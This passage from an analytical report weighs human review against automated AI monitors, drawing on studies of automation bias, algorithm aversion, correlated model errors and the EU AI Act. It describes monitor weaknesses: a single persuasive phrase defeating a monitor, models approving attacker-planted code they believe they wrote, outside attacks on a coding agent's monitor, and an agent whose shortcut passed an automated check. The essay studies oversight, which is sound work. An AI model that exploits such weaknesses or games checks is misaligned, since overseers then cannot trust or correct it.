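People usually did better with an AI's help than alone, but when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Combining them worked clearly better for creation tasks, such as writing or making images, than for decisions, though only 34 results covered creation tasks and the gain there could be due to chance. Human review of an AI overseer falls into both unfavourable categories, because approving or blocking a command is a decision and the AI is better than the human on routine prompts.

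One set of experiments in the pool shows how much relative skill matters. The researchers used the same screen layout and a 73% accurate AI for each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to believe the AI.

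More than 95% of the systems in the pool left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. The results therefore apply to the last rule in the first table and provide little evidence about arrangements where either the person or the AI can block. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because choosing the better of the human and the AI after the results are in favours whichever one was lucky. This matters most when the two perform similarly.

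The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find studies of generative AI, read them and extract the data, and it will keep adding new ones. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Humans and AI together did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. People checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the close match with the earlier analysis, which was done by hand, is reassuring.

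Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In 2024 they had found only three experiments with a planned division of labour, too few for a firm conclusion.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports a study at several hospitals in which radiologists using AI detected bleeding inside the skull more accurately than the AI alone. The AI alone missed 45 of roughly 1,100 bleeds and wrongly flagged 12.65% of the scans without one. AI-assisted radiologists missed 12 and wrongly flagged 0.17%. No bleed was missed by both, so flagging every scan that either one flagged would have caught all the bleeds in the study, but it would also have included all of the AI's false alarms.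 The researchers therefore recommend that specialists verify the AI's positive results, possibly after a delay, though a specialist could wrongly dismiss a real bleed during that check.

Another approach is to combine physicians' diagnoses with those of models, rather than asking physicians to judge a model's answer. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers did this for more than 2,000 written cases, using language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, or groups made up of only physicians or only models. Physicians and models made different mistakes, so pooling their answers cancelled some of them out. A hospital would still have to pay for several opinions on each patient.

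### Overruling a correct machine

People can make an accurate AI's results worse by rejecting its correct answers. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, first unaided and then, three months later, with an AI's answer beside each image. The AI alone got the main diagnosis right in 95 of the images.

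| Group | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Every group improved a great deal but still did worse than the AI. In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's original diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right 379 times. In the other 104 they rejected it and were right 33 times. Since the AI was wrong on five images, or 65 readings, at least 55 of those rejections must have been of a correct answer in favor of a wrong one.

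The professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the senior residents did, and ended up less accurate. Logg similarly found that professional forecasters lost accuracy by discounting an algorithm's advice. But the test probably made the AI look better than it is. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two specialists had agreed, which may have removed the ambiguous cases where experience matters most. The clinicians also typically spent three seconds on an image.

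An older trial found that access to a strong AI barely helped doctors diagnose difficult cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues warn against using this result to argue for diagnosis without physicians, because clinicians had already examined the patients and selected the relevant facts for each case.

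### Following a wrong one

The opposite error is automation bias, accepting a machine's output without enough checking. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews the evidence and describes two forms of this bias. People fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow its advice despite signs that it is wrong. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

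Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in tests. The AI correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

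Participants were right about 81% of the time in the first block, which was worse than the AI. In the last block they were right 58% of the time, far better than the AI but worse than their unaided answers, which stayed about as accurate as before. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the AI was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

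Schlicker and colleagues expected people to resist bad advice better if they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The half of participants who did so scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the rest. Their confidence in their own judgment had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI. The experiment was small, with ten recordings in each block, and the last block paired each sound with the wrong picture, which may have confused people. Even so, it casts doubt on the idea that doctors would catch mistakes if they thought for themselves first.

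The same participants relied on the AI too little when it was good and too much when it was bad. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other. They need a way to tell which of its answers are wrong, which is hard for someone worse at the task than the AI.

### Rare cases and fading skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Operators then have to handle the rare, difficult cases with less and less practice, because the machine handles everything else. Green adds that organisations usually adopt an automated system because it outperforms its operators, then ask those same operators to catch its mistakes.

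A person who reviews the commands an automated monitor allows might get little practice at spotting dangerous ones. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 90% of them, only about one in 10,000 of the commands it allows is dangerous. A person who reads 100 allowed commands a day would see a dangerous one about every 100 working days. If they caught 15% of these, they would stop one about every two and a half years. Planted commands like those in Anthropic's test would give reviewers practice, much as simulators let pilots rehearse emergencies.

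### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, developers of high-risk systems must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
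- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, says the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

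The Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, but being aware of the bias does little to reduce it. Green cites studies in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the human overseer must catch. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". It recommends first deciding whether the overseer is there to find errors, explain decisions or let people contest them, since each job needs different skills and powers.

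The Act specifies how to combine human and machine judgments for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them upholds 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones. If their errors are unrelated, the two together uphold 81% of true matches and only 4% of false ones. Losing some correct identifications is reasonable where a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate, even though a false match can do great harm in those settings.

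### When oversight rules protect a bad system

Green's main objection is that these requirements can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having an employee approve the results. Fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies assume. The policies then reassure the public about algorithms that agencies should have fixed or rejected, and shift blame for failures from the officials who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

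His example from Detroit fits this argument well. Police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed, though he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Better reviewers could not have made such a system reliable. Of every 100 matches, four would be right and 96 wrong. A reviewer who accepted all four right matches and rejected nine-tenths of the wrong ones would still accept almost ten wrong matches, so about 70% of the accepted matches would be wrong.

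Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when passing sentence. The court relied on judges' discretion as a safeguard, and upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a court has a reason to use scores only if they can sometimes change a sentence, and in that case it needs evidence that judges can recognise bad scores.

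Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised. His evidence mostly concerns risk scores and similar predictions, where the reviewer often can't find out the right answer, whereas a developer can look up what a command would delete.

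This difference supports the main reply to Green, that oversight can work when people have enough time, information and power to stop the system. In an example from his own review, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes in an algorithm's risk scores. The radiologists and the bird-watchers, who were at least as skilled in the subject as their machines, also improved on the machines' results.

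*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, sets out what effective human oversight of AI agents requires. Overseers need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, control what it may do and intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that developers provide approval prompts and pause buttons because these are easy to add, but neglect the information that would make them useful. They also argue that employers should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, because overseers who lack these become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

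Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers tested AI agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automated check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. This single case shows that careful human review can catch an error that an automated check misses, but not how often it does.

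The researchers had time to examine the work after it was finished, and they knew how a fly experiment should go. Few users have either the time or the expertise. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces, leaving a log of 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed, one person could read about 16 such logs in a working day. An organisation that wants this kind of oversight therefore has to choose a few of its agents' tasks to review.

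## When is it reasonable to prefer the human?

Insisting on human review can look irrational, because most people who review an AI agent's work lack the time or expertise to catch many errors. Legal scholars and psychologists disagree about when it actually is. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write that preferring a human "appears to be a serious mistake" when an algorithm does better. They warn of a "tragedy of algorithm aversion", in which people resist algorithms most for the gravest decisions, where greater accuracy would save the most lives. But they chose "appears" deliberately, because there may be a good reason to prefer the human in a particular case.

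### Better information and different goals

Sometimes the person has information the algorithm lacks. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a study in which IT support staff rejected an algorithm's advice when they foresaw that it would cause trouble elsewhere in the company's systems. Similarly, a developer who knows that a colleague still needs an old branch can reasonably overrule a monitor that would allow someone to delete it.

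A person may also be unusually good at the task. In decisions about bail, an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, but the best 10% outperformed the algorithm. A court that could identify those judges would do well to let them decide, but it may not know who they are. Developers who trust their own vigilance may likewise not know whether they are exceptional. In Shariff and colleagues' study, the typical driver claimed to be safer than three-quarters of other drivers, so many developers probably overrate themselves too.

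An algorithm may also serve someone else's goals. In another study, ride-hailing drivers often ignored an algorithm's advice about where to find passengers. The algorithm was designed to keep the whole fleet busy, not to raise each driver's income, so some drivers may have earned more by ignoring it, even though this looks like algorithm aversion. The developer of an AI overseer likewise decides which actions count as dangerous and how many false alarms to tolerate. A hospital that disagrees with those choices has a good reason to keep some decisions for its own staff, or to ask for a monitor it can adjust.

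Sunstein and Gaffe accept that people can reasonably care about things other than accuracy, such as taking responsibility for their own choices. This argument applies when people choose between their own judgment and an algorithm's, not between a stranger's and an algorithm's. By this argument, developers can reasonably insist on approving commands on their own computers if they accept the extra losses. It gives little support to people who demand that a company's employee approve the commands, or to developers whose mistakes would erase other people's data.

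### What death counts leave out

Slovic argued at the end of his 1987 article in *Science* that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do, one that includes legitimate concerns that experts' assessments usually omit. Two hazards can cause the same number of deaths and still differ in whether people chose the risk, who gets the benefits and whether the deaths come all at once.

Suppose one technology kills 100 people a year in separate accidents. Another has a one-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. Both kill 100 people a year on average, but someone who knows this can still reasonably fear the second more. Its accident could destroy a town and overwhelm every hospital nearby, and engineers would have no smaller accidents to learn from beforehand.

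Slovic's argument has limits. Dread is partly a belief about facts, such as how controllable a hazard is, and such beliefs can be wrong. A concern other than the death count also has to be weighed against the deaths, which rules out accepting any number of deaths from the first technology to avoid the second. Someone who would accept 200 a year is counting deaths in a catastrophe as twice as bad as other deaths.

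Concern about imposed risk doesn't always favour the human. Whether a company switches to an automated monitor or keeps inattentive human approvers, it exposes its customers to mistakes without asking them, and keeping the inattentive humans probably exposes them to more.

### When the protector does the harm

Sunstein had an earlier dispute about safety devices that harm the people they are supposed to protect. In 2005 he argued that people rely on moral heuristics, simple rules that usually work but sometimes misfire. A rule against lying, for example, misfires when a lie would save a life. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) accepted that people use such rules but disagreed with him about when the rule against betrayal misfires. They suggested it may be reasonable to avoid a safety product that could betray its user. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*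 (2005), Sunstein replied to his critics that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view.

The choice between two airbags supports Sunstein's view. The safer one cut the risk of dying from the crash by one percentage point but added a 0.01% risk of dying from the airbag. To reject it, a driver would have to think death by airbag more than 100 times as bad as death from the crash. Few moral views support that, since the driver dies in both cases. The preference for the less safe airbag also weakened in Gershoff and Koehler's later experiments when people saw a visual display of the risks, which suggests that some people had misjudged the numbers.

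Koehler and Gershoff's view is more persuasive when nobody knows the probabilities. If a protective device has harmed someone, its makers may have misjudged it, and the true risk may be higher than they say. Harm from an AI overseer would be more worrying evidence, because an attacker who has turned a monitor against one user will try the same trick on others, which doesn't happen with a defective airbag. Someone who avoids such a monitor may just be avoiding a risk of unknown size, which is reasonable even without a special aversion to betrayal. Human reviewers can also betray people, for instance by taking a bribe, but a bribe corrupts only the reviewer who takes it.

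### One flaw that defeats every check

The best technical reason to prefer people is common-cause failure, in which one flaw makes many checks, or the checker and the system it checks, fail together. Suppose an organisation's AI agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year, and human reviewers miss 200 of them. An automated monitor would miss only 50 in a normal year. But each year there is also a probability *q* that one flaw, such as a phrase that always persuades the monitor to approve, makes it miss all 1,000. The monitor's expected number of misses is

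50(1 − *q*) + 1,000*q* = 50 + 950*q*

This equals the human total of 200 when *q* is about 16%. If only the average number of misses matters, the monitor is better unless it fails completely more than about once every six years.

But 1,000 losses from a single flaw may do more harm than 1,000 unrelated ones. An organisation can restore a few databases at a time, but it may not survive losing all of them together. If each loss in a total failure is ten times as bad, the two options are equal when

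50(1 − *q*) + 10,000*q* = 200

which gives a *q* of about 1.5%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it turns Slovic's point about catastrophes into a number that people can argue about.

It would take about 200 years without a total failure to show with 95% confidence that *q* is below 1.5%, because if *q* were 1.5%, the chance of such a record would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even showing that *q* is below the 16% threshold would take about 18 years. Adding users doesn't reduce the number of years needed, because a million people who rely on the same monitor in the same year are all exposed to the same flaw. Their experience can provide a very precise estimate of the average miss rate but almost no information about *q*.

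The value of *q* may also change as AI systems change. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

This argument is weaker when the human reviewers are worse. In Anthropic's planted-command test, people missed about 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and the monitor missed 110. With those rates and the same factor of ten, the monitor is better unless *q* exceeds 7.6%. Showing that *q* is below 7.6% would still take about 38 years without a failure, far longer than any such monitor has existed.

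However, people don't need to be 95% confident before choosing. In the original example, someone who thinks *q* is probably around 1% should prefer the monitor, and someone who thinks it is around 5% should prefer the human reviewers. Both preferences are reasonable as long as the evidence is too weak to tell those values apart.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes make common-cause failure more likely. If the monitor has the same blind spot as the agent it checks, it will tend to miss the agent's mistakes. If several monitors share a blind spot, adding more of them won't help much.

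*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

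We should expect models to agree on wrong answers somewhat more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose them too. It is more worrying that the errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader got inflated scores, because the wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct. The inflation was largest for models from the same company or family as the grader.

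Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure is

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*)

where the expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in its answers.

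Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Much of this was legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One judge, from the Qwen family, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more like one another's.

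Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses through such overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about as much as those of

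*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of those "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the result was similar on another task with fixed answers, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

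These studies measure everyday mistakes on test questions rather than *q*, and a total failure might come from an attack unlike anything in those tests. But they do show that a second AI model provides much less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

### What would make a total failure less likely or less harmful?

People share blind spots too, so a fair comparison has to allow for a total failure of human review. For example, an approval prompt that hides what a script does will mislead almost every reviewer who sees it. If there were a 1% chance each year that a flaw like this made the human reviewers miss everything, their expected loss in the original example would rise from 200 to 298, counting each loss in a total failure as ten. The value of *q* below which the monitor is better would then rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

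People seem to share fewer blind spots than models. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are equivalent to four to six independent ones. But this figure overstates how independent their judgments are, because a mistake shared by most of the 100 people would have been counted as correct.

Combining different monitors can also help. If two monitors check every action and either can block it, the share of dangerous actions that both miss is

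*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The table applies this to the monitor that misses 50 in 1,000. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.07 are from Hossain and colleagues, who measured them in judgments of written answers, so the results are only illustrative for monitors that block actions.

| Second monitor | Misses alone, per 1,000 | Error correlation | Both miss, per 1,000 |
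|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 |
| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Equally good, from another leading company | 50 | 0.56 | 29 |
| Much weaker, but with different errors | 340 | 0.07 | 24 |

The weak monitor adds slightly more protection than the strong one, because its mistakes are different. But it would probably stop a great many harmless actions, so it would be more useful for flagging actions for review than for blocking them.

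When models vote, a more diverse panel can be less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models. On a second set of questions, built for safety training, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Buying monitors from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies.

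Organisations can also search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its monitor has a fatal flaw that someone will trigger this year. It hires attackers who would find such a flaw, if it existed, four times out of five. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

This is below the 1.5% threshold, and it might take weeks instead of two centuries. The team can check the "four times out of five" figure by secretly planting flaws and counting how many the attackers find, but that works only for the kinds of flaws somebody has thought to plant. Apollo Research's attacks on Claude Code's monitor exposed weaknesses that Anthropic then reduced. Such searches can work, then, but they can't prove that no flaws remain.

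An organisation can also limit the damage by noticing a total failure quickly. If it found and fixed the flaw within a month, the monitor would miss about 83 actions that month and 46 in the rest of the year. Even if each of the 83 missed actions counted as ten, the monitor would be better than the human reviewers unless *q* exceeded about 18%. Early detection therefore makes it much easier to justify relying on a monitor whose *q* nobody can measure. It is realistic for deleted databases, because people soon notice they are gone, but much less so for stolen data, because the theft may leave no visible trace.

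### Who reports the figures?

All these calculations depend on measured miss rates, and much of the evidence for automated monitors comes from the companies that sell them. The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a manufacturer do much of its own safety assessment.

A company can mislead people without falsifying anything, by publishing only its best test results. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, and its developer runs five tests with 52 dangerous actions each, the same number Anthropic used to measure its monitor's 17% miss rate. By chance, the best of the five tests would have a miss rate of about 5% on average. If the developer published only that test, the monitor would appear to miss about half as many dangerous actions as it does. Anthropic published the unflattering 17% and outside firms' successful attacks, which is some evidence that it doesn't select its results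 this way, but customers can't see which tests a company has left out.

Tests run in good faith can also overstate how well a monitor will work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models as they judged actions produced by themselves or by another source. The models were more lenient when the action appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect, so the bias seems to come from the layout of the conversation.

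The leniency was greatest when the model had actually produced the action. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of examples from other sources, and such a test would largely miss the problem. In one coding test, GPT-5 rated its own working code above its own faulty code 99% of the time when it saw the code in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it gave the rating in the same response in which it wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently help.

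Claude Code's monitor probably avoids most of this bias, because it evaluates the command separately and doesn't receive the agent's explanations. A customer choosing between monitors should still ask whether the developer tested each one in the setup it will run in.

Distrust of the developer is a good reason to want independent tests, but only a weak reason to prefer human approval. The 13.6% catch rate for people also comes from Anthropic, so someone who rejects the company's figures has no reliable number for either side. The outside test on vague requests can't show whether people or the AI do better, because no human reviewers took it.

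Organisations can measure their own reviewers without relying on the developer by planting fake dangerous commands, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many the reviewers stop. If the reviewers stop nearly all of them, the organisation has good evidence for keeping human review.

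## Does resistance fade, and what changes it?

Staff or customers can still want a person to decide even when an organisation has good evidence for its AI monitor. Researchers have tested several ways to change their minds. Most of the tests involved algorithms that forecast or recommend, so the results apply to AI-based oversight only by analogy.

### A little control

The best-known remedy is to let people change the algorithm's answer slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and all of them read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the people who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model over their own judgment. The share was 76% among people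 who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

In another experiment, with 816 people online, even slight control over a model's forecasts made people more willing to use it. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. That rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 71% with a limit of five and 68% with a limit of two. A change of two percentiles makes little difference when the model is typically off by 17.5, and people with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about changing it.

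Narrow limits on adjustments also protected accuracy. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for ten more. People who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 for people who used the model alone. The average error was 20.3 for people who could adjust the forecasts without limit and 24.5 for people who relied on themselves. People picked their own methods, so some of these differences may reflect skill.

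People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust slightly, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. In a further test with about 2,000 people, allowing small adjustments raised use of the model from 46% to 69% and use of another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People may be reluctant to commit to any adviser they know can make mistakes.

An AI overseer either allows or blocks a command, so users can't adjust its answer by two percentiles. The closest equivalent is to give them a limited number of overrides. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the monitor has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March. It would block about 48 commands, eight of them dangerous. A user who could overrule only five blocks would release fewer than one dangerous command on average, even if they picked the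 five at random. With unlimited overrides, they could release all eight.

### Reminders, repairs and wording

Thinking about human failings can also make AI look better. The University of Exeter announcement *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes an experiment by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues with about 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated, in random order, how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI and by human recruiters. Those who considered human recruiters first worried less about AI. A second Exeter announcement, *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, adds that those who considered AI first worried more about human recruiters.

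Neither announcement gives the size of these shifts. The experiment changed only the order of two questions in one survey, so it can't show how long the shifts last. It suggests that opinions about AI depend partly on what people compare it with. Anthropic's planted-command test compared people and the monitor directly, but a reminder that human reviewers get tired would not, by itself, be evidence that a monitor works.

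If people abandon a machine because they expect it to repeat its mistakes, evidence that it learns from them should help. Dietvorst's experiments couldn't test this, because the model never improved. They do show that people don't always abandon a model that makes errors. After learning their first-round results, more than 80% of each group in the third experiment still chose to use the model in some way, usually combined with their own judgment. In the 2015 experiments, where people had to choose between the model and a human, many were less willing to use the model after seeing its errors.

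Developers of AI overseers can offer evidence that their systems learn. Claude Code's check, for example, got better at stopping Apollo Research's attacks, including ones Anthropic had not seen. Simply saying that the system "learns from experience" might also reassure people, but it would give them no evidence that the claim is true.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which the person and the algorithm interact worked better than remedies aimed at the person or the algorithm, with an effect of 0.55. On the same scale, the rise from 32% to 76% in Dietvorst's first experiment is about 1.05, and the rise from 47% to 70% in the second is about 0.53.

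The average remedy is about as strong as the average aversion Zehnle and colleagues found (0.21), so it might roughly cancel a typical person's reluctance. The comparison is imprecise because the two analyses pooled different experiments with different outcomes.

Capogrosso and colleagues single out two remedies as especially promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither gives people the algorithm's error rate. Popularity is some evidence of quality when users can judge the results, as they can with a restaurant, but users of an AI monitor may never learn about the dangerous commands it allowed.

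### What experience does

Acceptance does not reliably grow with time. Swiss acceptance of AI fell after ChatGPT's release, and Waymo's growing ridership mostly reflects the behavior of willing customers. Random assignment gives better evidence because it removes the difference between people who seek out a machine and those who avoid it.

Dietvorst's third experiment did this over two rounds. In the first, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while the rest could adjust them. When everyone chose a method for the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose the model alone, compared with 12% of the others. Having limited control first therefore made people more willing to give it up. But only the people who could adjust forecasts had made any of their own, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that they may have learned how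 hard the task was, which could explain part of the difference.

If the result holds for AI-based oversight, an organisation that wants people to accept a monitor should let them overrule it a few times at first. Utah's acne pilot also removes human control in stages.

A serious failure that nobody expected is different from the errors in these experiments, which were modest and which everyone had read about beforehand. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash despite its earlier uneventful flights. If a developer publishes a monitor's miss rate before anything goes wrong, users at least have a way to tell an ordinary miss from a sign that the monitor is worse than they thought.

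### Baseball's compromise

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, tested two kinds of automation for years and then chose between them based on people's preferences. When a batter lets a pitch go by, an umpire rules whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box over home plate. Cameras can now measure this, and one option was to use them for every call. For the 2026 season, the league instead chose a challenge system, in which the umpire makes the call and a player can ask to have it checked against the cameras.

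Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) reports that only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and that they must do so immediately. Twelve cameras track the pitch, and the scoreboard shows the result. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine confirms the umpire's call.

The league tried both systems in Triple-A, the highest minor league, and polled players and field staff there in 2024. Of those polled, 54% preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation. In a similar survey a year earlier, the figures were 60%, 24% and 16%. The two groups may have differed, but another season of testing evidently did not increase support for full automation. Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, called the players' strong preference for challenges a key factor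 in the decision.

The umpires, by contrast, apparently wanted the machine to call every pitch. According to Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred* (2025), the commissioner said they preferred this because a challenge shows them to be wrong "in front of 48,000 people". This is his account of their view, and *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025) predicts that their union will oppose full automation. Still, human reviewers of AI agents may feel the same way about a monitor that publicly corrects them.

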